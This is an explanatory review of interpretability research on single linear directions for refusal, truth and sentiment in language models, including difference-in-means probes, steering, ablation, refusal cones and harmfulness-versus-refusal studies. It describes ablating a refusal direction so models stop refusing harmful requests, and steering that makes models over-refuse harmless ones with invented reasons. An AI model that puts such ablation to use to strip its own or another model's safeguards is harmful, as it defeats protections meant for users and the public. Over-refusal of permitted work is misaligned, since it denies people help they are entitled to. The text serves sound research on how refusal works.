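# Single linear directions for refusal, truth and sentiment in language models

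## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. As it runs, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers study what information those numbers carry and how the program uses it. Several groups have reported that a concept can correspond to a single direction in the space of these numbers, much as "north" is a single direction on a map. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported such a direction for declining harmful requests. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported one that separates true statements from false ones, and *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reported one that runs from negative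 to positive sentiment. Refusing a request, taking a statement to be true and taking a film to be good are all evaluations of a kind, so these findings raise the question of whether a model's values depend on a few such directions, or whether each direction summarises part of a wider structure and fails outside the setting where researchers found it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and eighty or so in a large one. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. An attention step adds information from the tokens that came before, and a small network called an MLP adds the result of a further calculation on that token alone. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues,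 slightly simplified:

x ← x + Attention(x and the earlier tokens' vectors), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Each step adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, credits this idea to an Anthropic post on the mathematics of these models. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its running total there, typically thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. Developers train a base model only to predict text, and further training as an assistant turns it into a post-trained model.

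### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than these models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) described word vectors in which "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" was closest to "Queen". The step from man to woman was roughly the same as the step from king to queen, so it could be thought of as a gender direction. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), one set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in earlier tests but under 30 per cent in a larger one. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic applied the idea to the activations of neural networks. Their wording, that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, became the standard form of the linear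 representation hypothesis. By the survey's count, five papers had used that phrase by the end of 2022, and 612 by the end of 2025.

In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every feature is a direction. This has counterexamples, such as a recurrent network, cited by Lee and colleagues, that encodes a token's position in concentric shells. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. The survey's remedy is to test one claim at a time, with the model, layer, feature and data all fixed in advance. A small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers trained to detect black and white pieces from its activations were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the same kind of classifier looked for "my piece" and "your piece"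 instead, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the 2022 definition had merged two ideas: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features add together and scale in strength as vectors do. Olah regards the second idea as more fundamental, and it can hold without the first. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reported that the small model GPT-2 arranges the months of the year in a circle. Representing a circle takes two directions, which together define a subspace (the set of all their combinations). The presence of a circle does not prove that the model uses it to compute, however. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that such shapes can emerge when a network compresses many one-dimensional features whose occurrences are correlated.

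### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest way to find a direction starts with two sets of texts that differ in the concept of interest. A researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

This vector, d, is the difference in means. Dividing it by its length gives the direction, r̂ = d / ‖d‖, which has length 1. Suppose activations held three numbers instead of thousands, and positive film reviews averaged (4, 5, 1) while negative ones averaged (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number is 0 because it is the same in both averages.

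To see where a new text falls, one computes its projection, the amount of its activation x that lies along the direction:

p = x · r̂ = x₁r̂₁ + x₂r̂₂ + x₃r̂₃ + …

For a review with the activation (3, 1, 2) this gives 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.6. The average positive review projects to 6.4 and the average negative one to 1.4, so a cut-off halfway between them, at 3.9, would class the new review as negative. A direction together with a cut-off is a linear probe. Researchers often fit the probe's weights w and offset b to labelled examples by logistic regression, which converts the result into a probability:

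P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

AUROC, a common score for probes, is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on where the cut-off is set. If two positive reviews project to 5 and 2 and two negative ones to 3 and 1, the positive review has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

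Two methods applied to the same texts can find different directions. Logistic regression looks for the boundary that best separates the classes. Marks and Tegmark explain that if a second feature varies in the data, and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, the fitted probe tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. The difference in means still points along the truth direction in this case. Correlations in the data cause a separate problem. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of French texts that happen to be mostly about men, where a probe for French would also pick up some maleness. The difference in means has this problem too, because it includes any other average difference between the two sets.

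Cosine similarity measures how closely two such vectors agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tigges and colleagues used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2. The directions from logistic regression and the difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The least similar pair scored 0.73, and a random vector scored below 0.03 against all five.

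Directions also serve to change what a model does. Steering adds a multiple α of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes the part that lies along it:

steering: x′ = x + α r̂

ablation: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Steering the review at (3, 1, 2) by 2 moves it to (4.2, 2.6, 2). Its projection rises from 2.6 to 4.6, above the cut-off of 3.9, so the probe now classes it as positive. Ablating the original review gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose projection is 0. In this example, 0 is below even the average negative review's projection of 1.4, so ablation doesn't make the review neutral. Some experimenters therefore set the projection to an average value instead of zero.

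All these formulas rely on lengths and angles in activation space, which training does not determine. Park and colleagues showed that one can stretch the vectors a model uses for contexts and apply the opposite stretch to its vectors for output words, which changes the angles between vectors but leaves every predicted probability the same. Their proof covers only the last layer. The choice of coordinates also affects comparisons between a probe and a steering vector. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that a difference in means is a displacement within the space, whereas probe weights are a rule for computing a number from an activation, so the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we double the first number of every activation in the film example, the difference in means becomes (6, 4, 0), but the weights that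 return the same projections as before become (0.3, 0.8, 0). The cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.81, though nothing about the reviews has changed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector used to read it can in principle be almost perpendicular, unless both have lengths close to 1. A moderate cosine between two published directions is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things.

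### Readable, steerable, relied on

Saying that a model "has a direction" for a concept can mean three things. The concept may be readable, so that an observer can recover it from the projection of the model's activations onto the direction. It may be steerable, so that pushing activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Or the model may rely on the direction, meaning that its own computation on ordinary inputs uses that projection. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between the formation of a representation and its use, and say that the literature often conflates them. The three meanings here further divide use into steering and reliance. Experiments have found concepts that are readable but not steerable, and directions that can steer a model even though it doesn't rely on them.

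*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a direction that can be used to read a concept but not to reliably steer the model. People gamble differently depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is settled or exists only on paper. In Gemma, a family of open models from Google, a linear probe could detect which of the two a prompt described, even for prompts unlike those used to find the direction. Pushing along that direction did not reliably change the model's risky choices. The result covers one concept in one model, and it may be partly due to the task requiring numerical answers.

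*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between what a probe detects and what drives a model's answer at the level of individual components. Tiwari and colleagues took a truth probe for a Gemma model instructed to answer deceptively, and split the model's activations into 16,384 components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They ranked the components by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. The two top-16 lists shared only two components, though that is far more than chance would produce. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones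 flipped 1 per cent. When they ranked components on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12 per cent flipped by components high on both lists and 8.5 per cent by those high only for the probe. Alignment with the probe is thus a poor guide to which components drive an answer, though better than choosing them at random.

Steering with a direction can also work when the model does not strictly need that direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a language direction reliably switched the language several models wrote in. Removing the direction had strong effects in some settings but did not erase the models' ability to track which language they were using. The paper concludes that the direction is one useful part of a broader representation.

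A further problem with steering is its size. Pushing the example review by 20 would put it at (15, 17, 2), well beyond any average in the data, and a model's reaction to an activation that no text produces is poor evidence about how it handles text. Tigges and colleagues voice this worry about their own steering runs. They put more weight on a gentler test, directional patching, in which the experimenter replaces only the projection of one text with the projection of another:

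x′ = x + (x_other · r̂ − x · r̂) r̂

Patching replaces a quantity inside the model with its value from another input. If the answer changes to match the new value, the model was probably using that quantity. Patching and ablation on ordinary inputs give the most direct evidence that a model uses a quantity, but neither is conclusive. A model can store the same information in two places, so removing one copy may change little. An ablation that has a large effect may have disrupted some other part of the model's processing.

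### Two readings of the evidence

A direction that passes some of these tests can be interpreted in two ways. It may be a foundational axis, which keeps its meaning across settings and which the model's other evaluations depend on. Or it may be a projection of a relational structure, a pattern of similarities and differences among many representations, of which it shows only one aspect. The months, which lie on a circle, illustrate the second interpretation. Subtracting the average of the winter months from the average of the summer months gives a direction that separates July from January perfectly but assigns April and October the same value. This method yields a direction whenever two sets of texts have different averages, whatever the shape of the structure behind them.

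No school of researchers defends either reading in exactly this form. They mark two ends of a range, and they lead to different expectations.

| | Foundational axis | Projection of a relational structure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Different methods and datasets converge on one direction | Several distinct directions do the job, depending on the contrast used to find them |
| Normal reliance | The judgement goes through the direction, and ablation removes it | The direction carries part of the judgement, and some of it survives ablation |
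| New settings | The direction keeps its meaning | Separation weakens, or reverses, as other features of the texts change |
| Other value judgements | Steering shifts them together, in a consistent sense | Effects stay local or spread unevenly |
| Other models | A counterpart with the same causal role | A counterpart where training produced similar relations, with a role that may differ |

The row on new settings concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data on which researchers found a direction and the data on which they use it. This row is often the easiest to test, since it needs only new texts and an existing probe. The row on other value judgements matters most for the word "foundational". A direction that met every other requirement in that column but failed this one would reliably control one behaviour, but there would be no grounds for calling it the basis of anything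 wider.

Finding the same direction in many models does not by itself decide between the readings. If capability requires a good-bad axis, every capable model will have one. But models that learn from much the same human writing will also pick up similar patterns of relations, and applying the same contrast to those patterns will produce corresponding directions. The comparison is also indirect. Two models may use vectors of different lengths, and their coordinates have no shared meaning, so, as Yao and colleagues note, researchers compare the structure that each model imposes on a common set of inputs. Models that agree on those inputs may still differ on others. It would be more informative to learn whether the matching directions have the same causal effects in each model and fail on the same kinds of text.

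### Representing something as good and valuing it

A historian can know which deeds a Roman senator would have called honourable without wanting to do any of them. Language models constantly need this kind of knowledge because the text they predict is full of other people's praise and blame. When a model's activations separate glowing reviews from hostile ones, they represent the text's valence, which is how good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, the reviewer makes the subject out to be.

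An agent values something if it tends to choose, promote or protect it in more than one kind of situation, even when that means giving up something else. A model can rely on a direction without valuing the concept it represents. For example, it may need its sentiment direction to predict that a furious review will end with the word "terrible", but this involves no preference about films. Steering doesn't prove valuing either. A model pushed towards the positive end may write praise, but it might do the same if an instruction told it to play an enthusiast. Evidence of valuing would have to come from choices that shift in step with the direction across tasks that have little else in common. Of the three concepts, refusal comes closest to this, because declining a request is something the model does as well as represents. But a trained habit of declining certain kinds of wording could produce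 the same behaviour without any judgement of harm.

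## Does one direction control refusal?

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, and the models usually do so with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". These phrases make refusals easy to count, so refusal is a convenient test of whether one direction can control a behaviour. Arditi and colleagues originally claimed that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Later experiments support the claim that a single direction can be enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but contradict the stronger claim that each model has only one such direction, or that every kind of refusal depends on it.

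### The experiment behind the claim

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. They did this at many points in the model and kept the vector that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least. When they added that vector to the model's activations on 100 harmless instructions, models began to refuse instructions they would normally follow. For example, a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters, asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, would ordinarily list benefits such as improved flexibility and less back pain. With the vector added, it declined to answer, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers instead removed the vector's direction from the activations, the models refused harmful requests much less often, and their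 scores on most general tests hardly changed. An exception was TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to popular misconceptions.

The yoga answer contains an invented reason as well as a refusal. Perhaps the added direction made the model treat the question as harmful. Or perhaps it only made the model start refusing, and ordinary text prediction supplied the reason, since an answer that begins "I am unable to" usually goes on to say why. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in the late layers of three small models that controls the opening words of a refusal. The logit lens, which applies a model's final step to a vector to see which words it makes more likely, gave "Regret" and "Alas" for this direction in a Gemma model and "As" in a Qwen model. In two of the three models, a single intervention made every answer open like a refusal.

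Arditi and colleagues named their direction for its effect on refusal, and allowed that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Other researchers have since reported a separate direction for harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues also described their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to find such a direction. The "single" direction in their title is the one vector their procedure picks for each model. The procedure's success shows that one vector is enough to control refusal, but not whether other vectors would have worked as well.

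The basic result extends to newer designs. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that one direction also strongly affects refusal in three models that send each token through only some of their sub-networks. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that this reasoning can lead it into or out of a refusal.

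### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether other directions could also control refusal. They searched for directions with two properties, rather than starting from average activations. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make refusal less likely without changing answers to harmless requests. They then looked for regions of activation space in which every direction has both properties.

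The regions they found are cones. A cone of n dimensions contains every vector that one can build from n perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ to bₙ, without using negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is zero or more and at least one is above zero

With two such vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane inside a right angle, and with three it is the space inside the corner of a room. The definition excludes negative amounts because a negative amount of one vector could weaken refusal while the others strengthen it.

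Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 random directions from each cone to check that directions throughout it worked, not just those at its edges. Results worsened as they added dimensions, because more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect. This decline began at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. They suggest a plausible reason is that larger models have larger residual streams, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

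The edges of these cones are perpendicular to each other, yet each of them affects refusal. A narrow cone would not have been surprising, because pushing along close neighbours of a refusal direction moves the activations in much the same way, so they will usually control refusal too. But even the direction through the exact middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each edge. Two research teams could therefore find quite different directions in the same model and both be right that theirs affects refusal.

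The cones are mainly evidence about steering. A search for directions that change behaviour may find some that the model never uses on ordinary text. Wollschläger and colleagues tested for this and found that adding specially constructed text to a prompt could change how strongly the activations expressed one of their new directions. People do not normally write such text, so the test does not show how much everyday refusals depend on that direction. The researchers also acknowledge that they fitted all the directions to the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

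### Why perpendicular directions can interact

It is tempting to conclude that perpendicular refusal directions must belong to separate mechanisms. The arithmetic seems to support this. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, removing v from an activation x leaves the projection on r unchanged:

r · (x − (x · v) v) = r · x

This equation holds only at the point where v is removed. Every later layer computes its output from the whole activation, so the amount of r it adds may depend on the amount of v. Suppose an activation has a projection of 2 on r and 3 on v, and a later layer adds half of the v projection to the r projection. The projection on r rises to 3.5. If we remove v first, the layer adds nothing and the projection on r stays at 2. Removing v therefore lowers the final projection on r by over 40 per cent, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

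Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in practice. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, removed one of the two, and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations at each layer. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer in question,

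cos(x, u) is the same with and without v, and cos(x, v) is the same with and without u

Here x is the activation at that layer, and "without" means that the experimenter removed the direction from this layer and the earlier ones. Because the comparison also covers later layers, it detects indirect effects that checking the angle alone would miss.

Several directions nearly met this standard while still affecting refusal far more than random directions did. Each new direction had to be independent of all the earlier ones, and later directions had weaker effects. In a small Gemma model, the effects of several such directions added up when they were combined, as one would expect if each contributed something of its own. This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, but the standard concerns how strongly each direction appears in the activations, and two directions can be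 independent in that sense and still feed into the same decision later on. Since both change whether the model refuses, their effects have to meet somewhere before the output.

A direction that was not designed to represent refusal can also affect it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) studied a direction for a compliant persona, a character that goes along with what users want. Pushing a model towards this persona makes it refuse less. The persona direction has a cosine with the refusal direction of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, and the paper argues that the two directions are too far from opposite for the effect to be simple cancellation. Some direct cancellation does occur, because at a cosine of −0.28, a push of 10 units along the persona direction reduces the projection on the refusal direction by 2.8 units. The rest of the effect must come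 from how later layers process the changed activation.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The experiments described so far mostly concern harmful requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Six concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits. These are unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person, for example by assuming it has a body. Another two cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because its wording resembles that of a harmful one.

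In a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though the full range was much wider.

| Pair of refusal categories | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Humanizing and indeterminate requests | 0.68 |
| General safety and over-refusal | 0.63 |
| Help with crimes and indeterminate requests | 0.57 |
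| Hate speech and humanizing requests | 0.42 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

These differences are larger than sampling noise would explain. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a category's direction from different prompts of the same kind, the cosine between the two directions averaged at least 0.95. The categories also form sensible groups, with the safety and policy directions close to each other and further from those for unclear or impossible requests. However, part of the distance may come from subject matter. Requests about crime differ from incomplete questions in topic and wording as well as in the reason for refusing, and a difference in means includes all three.

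Although the directions point different ways, they had similar effects on how often models refused. Joad and colleagues steered three models (from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families) along each direction in turn. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and before steering each model refused exactly half of each kind. Under strong steering, both refusal rates approached 100 per cent for almost every direction, so the models refused more often but didn't get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

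The directions are hard to compare when a model refuses nearly everything, so moderate steering of the Gemma model is more informative. At one strength, the direction for help with crimes led it to refuse 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 66 per cent of harmless ones. With the humanizing direction, it refused only 38 per cent of harmless prompts at that strength, but at twice the strength it refused 100 per cent of harmful prompts and 66 per cent of harmless ones. The two directions therefore give almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, but the humanizing direction needs stronger steering. The direction for incomplete requests was the main exception. Even with strong steering along it, the Llama model refused only 65 per cent of harmful prompts and the Qwen model 50 per cent.

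The directions differed more in the reasons that models gave for refusing. An AI judge sorted the steered refusals by reason, such as safety, the model's own limits or an unclear request. When the experimenters steered the Gemma model along the humanizing direction, it cited its limits as an AI in every refusal. When they steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, it said the request was unclear in 76 per cent of refusals. The prompts were harmful and the model would have refused them anyway, so the steering had replaced the natural reason with an irrelevant one. The reasons depended less on the direction in the other two models, which both cited safety most often when steered along the humanizing direction.

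When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, the models refused few requests in most of the safety categories, but they still refused between 11 and 49 per cent of the unclear, unsupported or humanizing requests, depending on the category and the model. Refusals unrelated to safety therefore seem to depend partly on something other than that direction.

### Shared and category-specific features

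To find out why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers call these directions features (or latents) and try to work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it. The autoencoders for the Gemma model had 16,384 features per layer, and only a small share were active for any one token.

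For each refusal category, the researchers looked for features that are active more often when the model rightly refuses a request than when it rightly answers one:

score = (share of refused prompts with the feature active) − (share of answered prompts with the feature active)

Joad and colleagues ranked the features by this score and compared the top 1,000 for each of the eleven categories. At each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. They call these features a shared core. The remaining features belong to one or a few categories, and some match a particular style of refusal, such as a short "I don't understand" or a legal disclaimer.

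Steering with the average of ten high-scoring features reproduced the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while steering with randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. The researchers could also rebuild each category's direction quite accurately from its top features, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original. They conclude that the eleven directions are different mixtures of largely the same features.

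The size of the shared core is less certain than its existence. Ten features were enough for steering, so many of those lower down a list of 1,000 may have little to do with refusal. It is also unclear what the shared features represent. GPT-4 labelled one of them as requests for communications that harm the public when given examples from all the datasets together, but as requests for unsupported media when given only examples about the model's limits. The researchers take this to mean that such features depend on context and do not each detect one fixed category.

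### How many dimensions does control need?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, turned the dispute into a measurement. The steering dimensionality of a behaviour is the smallest number of dimensions that a subspace needs in order to control the behaviour reliably. Control has to work both ways, so that adding the directions produces the behaviour and removing them suppresses it. The score, S(k), is the share of responses from a k-dimensional intervention that show the intended change and are still coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if the score keeps improving, or at least does not fall, up to t dimensions and then levels off:

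S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k is less than t

S(k) ≈ S(t) when k is t or more

Coherence is required because a model that produces gibberish has stopped refusing, but this doesn't show that the experimenter controls its refusals.

Wang and colleagues tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models, and further dimensions added little. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues. Different methods of building the subspace gave different directions that worked about equally well, which fits the existence of cones. All three methods succeeded in the Qwen model, but principal component analysis failed in the Llama model. This failure is not very surprising, because principal component analysis subtracts the average difference between the two sets of examples before finding directions,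 and a difference in means relies on that average.

The results were different for refusals in general contexts, where the models were instructed to refuse everything and so declined harmless questions, such as one about the differences between nuclear fission and fusion. Even five dimensions did not give reliable control. In the Llama model, adding directions worked about as well with three dimensions as with more, but removing them did not suppress refusal. In the Qwen model, removing them changed the refusals but made the answers less coherent. The steering dimensionality of these refusals is therefore more than five, if any number of dimensions is enough.

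Wang and colleagues did not use quite the same method for the two kinds of refusal. For safety refusals, they contrasted harmful with harmless requests and took the activations before the model answered. For general refusals, they contrasted a refusing answer with a helpful answer to the same question and took the activations at the end of each answer. The second method may capture the text of a refusal and miss what led the model to refuse, so there might be better directions for general refusal that it cannot find.

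Another test avoids part of this problem by removing the same safety subspace for both kinds of refusal. This suppressed refusals of harmful requests but had little effect on refusals that followed an order to refuse everything, so the two kinds must differ in what they depend on. A natural explanation is that a model told to refuse everything is following an instruction, much as it would follow an instruction to answer in French, and does not need the response to harmful content that it learned in safety training. Wang and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and their test sets were small, with 50 examples per setting.

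### Enough for control without being the whole mechanism

These findings conflict only if "refusal is mediated by a single direction" means that no other direction in the model has the same effect. Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, which doesn't imply that it is unique. For example, a model might refuse when the sum of several signals is above 4, and a harmful request might produce one signal of 3 and another of 2. Removing either signal would bring the sum below 4, so each is necessary. On a harmless request that produces no signal, adding 5 to either one would be sufficient to cause a refusal. An experimenter who knew about only one of the signals could correctly report that it is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

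Simple geometry can also explain how the eleven directions of Joad and colleagues can have moderate cosines and similar effects. Suppose that two directions consist of the same shared part, c, and a different specific part each, s₁ and s₂. If all three parts are perpendicular and the two specific parts have the same length, the cosine between the directions is

cos = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖s‖²)

When the shared part and the specific parts are equally long, the cosine is 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. Moving the activations 1 unit along either direction then moves them 0.71 units along the shared part, which would make the model more likely to refuse. The specific part could affect the reason it gives. This does not explain the pair with a cosine of −0.06, because those directions have almost no shared part, yet both raised the Gemma model's refusal rate above 90 per cent. The effects of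 such pairs may combine only in later layers, as they did for the perpendicular directions that Wollschläger and colleagues studied.

The best test of a shared part would compare refusals that differ as little as possible except in their grounds. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts to do this. A set might consist of four requests for someone's contact details. In one, the person does not exist, so the model should say that it doesn't know. In another, the person is real but the information is private, so the model should decline for safety reasons. The other two are controls, similar requests that the model can properly answer. Subtracting each control from its refusal gives one direction for refusals based on lack of knowledge and one for refusals based on safety.

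In six models (three standard models and a further-trained version of each), the two directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. These values are well above most that Joad and colleagues found between safety refusals and other kinds, which suggests that differences in topic and wording account for some of the distance between the eleven directions. The different choice of layer may also contribute. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.75 means that the shared part makes up three quarters of each direction's squared length.

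Son and colleagues found that a probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals for lack of knowledge, with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. But a probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. The parts specific to each kind of refusal separated clearly only in the last few layers. In one of the models, the logit lens linked the shared part to words such as "sorry" and "regret", and the part specific to safety to "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers call the process "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later settles on the grounds. When they steered the models, the shared tendency to refuse appeared in all three families, though much more strongly in Llama than in Gemma. They have weaker evidence that the specific parts change the stated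 reason, because they give only example answers to one matched pair of prompts.

For safety refusals, the original direction meets one condition for a foundational axis, because the behaviour largely disappears without it. It fails the uniqueness condition, because other directions, some of them perpendicular to it, have the same effect. Its role also depends on why the model is refusing. It overlaps strongly with the direction for questions that the model cannot answer, accounts for only part of the refusals of unclear or unsupported requests, and has little influence when the model is following an instruction to refuse.

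## Does the refusal direction express a judgement of harm?

A person who declines a harmful request has usually judged that it would do harm. A language model could decline without making that judgement. If the refusal direction only makes a model more likely to write "I'm sorry", it isn't an evaluation of anything, however reliably it controls behaviour. But if the projection onto it depends on how harmful the model represents a request as being, the direction at least carries the result of an evaluation. Arditi and colleagues left both possibilities open.

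### What the usual contrast mixes together

The usual recipe contrasts harmful prompts, which the model refuses, with harmless ones, which it answers. The two sets differ in topic and wording, in whether the model represents the request as harmful, and in whether it is about to refuse. The difference in means includes all of these:

d ≈ (topic and wording) + (judged harm) + (coming refusal)

Suppose that topic adds nothing to the direction, and that judged harm and upcoming refusal add perpendicular vectors of equal length. The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both. It would detect harmful prompts and also control refusal, but neither result would show what it represents. Researchers also disagree on what to call it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it a refusal direction. It excludes harmful prompts that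 the model is unlikely to refuse, which ties the contrast more closely to refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses nearly the same method and calls the result a harmfulness direction.

Joad and colleagues tested how much a refusal direction depends on the topic of the prompts used to compute it. They took the 32 prompts behind a refusal category's direction, kept the subject matter, and rewrote them to invite a different kind of refusal. They then recomputed the direction and steered a Gemma 2 model with it. They conclude that such directions mainly track the reason for refusing rather than the topic. But they saw no measurable change when they rewrote safety prompts as incomplete or unsupported requests, and this section concerns the safety direction. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of a family of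 open models, reports that a direction can depend on superficial vocabulary or sentence structure, so a high AUROC on familiar kinds of prompt may overstate what the direction captures.

### Where in the prompt each signal appears

One way to distinguish judged harm from refusal is to study cases where they disagree. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after fixed tokens marking the end of the user's turn. They then checked whether each activation was closer to those for refused harmful instructions or to those for accepted harmless ones.

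The activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it refused were closer to the other harmless ones. The activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues point out that this second grouping could still be based on harm if the model accepted some harmful instructions because it represented them as harmless.

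Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to steering. They computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, and tested both in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers could not distinguish the directions by refusals alone.

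To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. If the refusal direction expressed a judgement of harm, adding it should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly".

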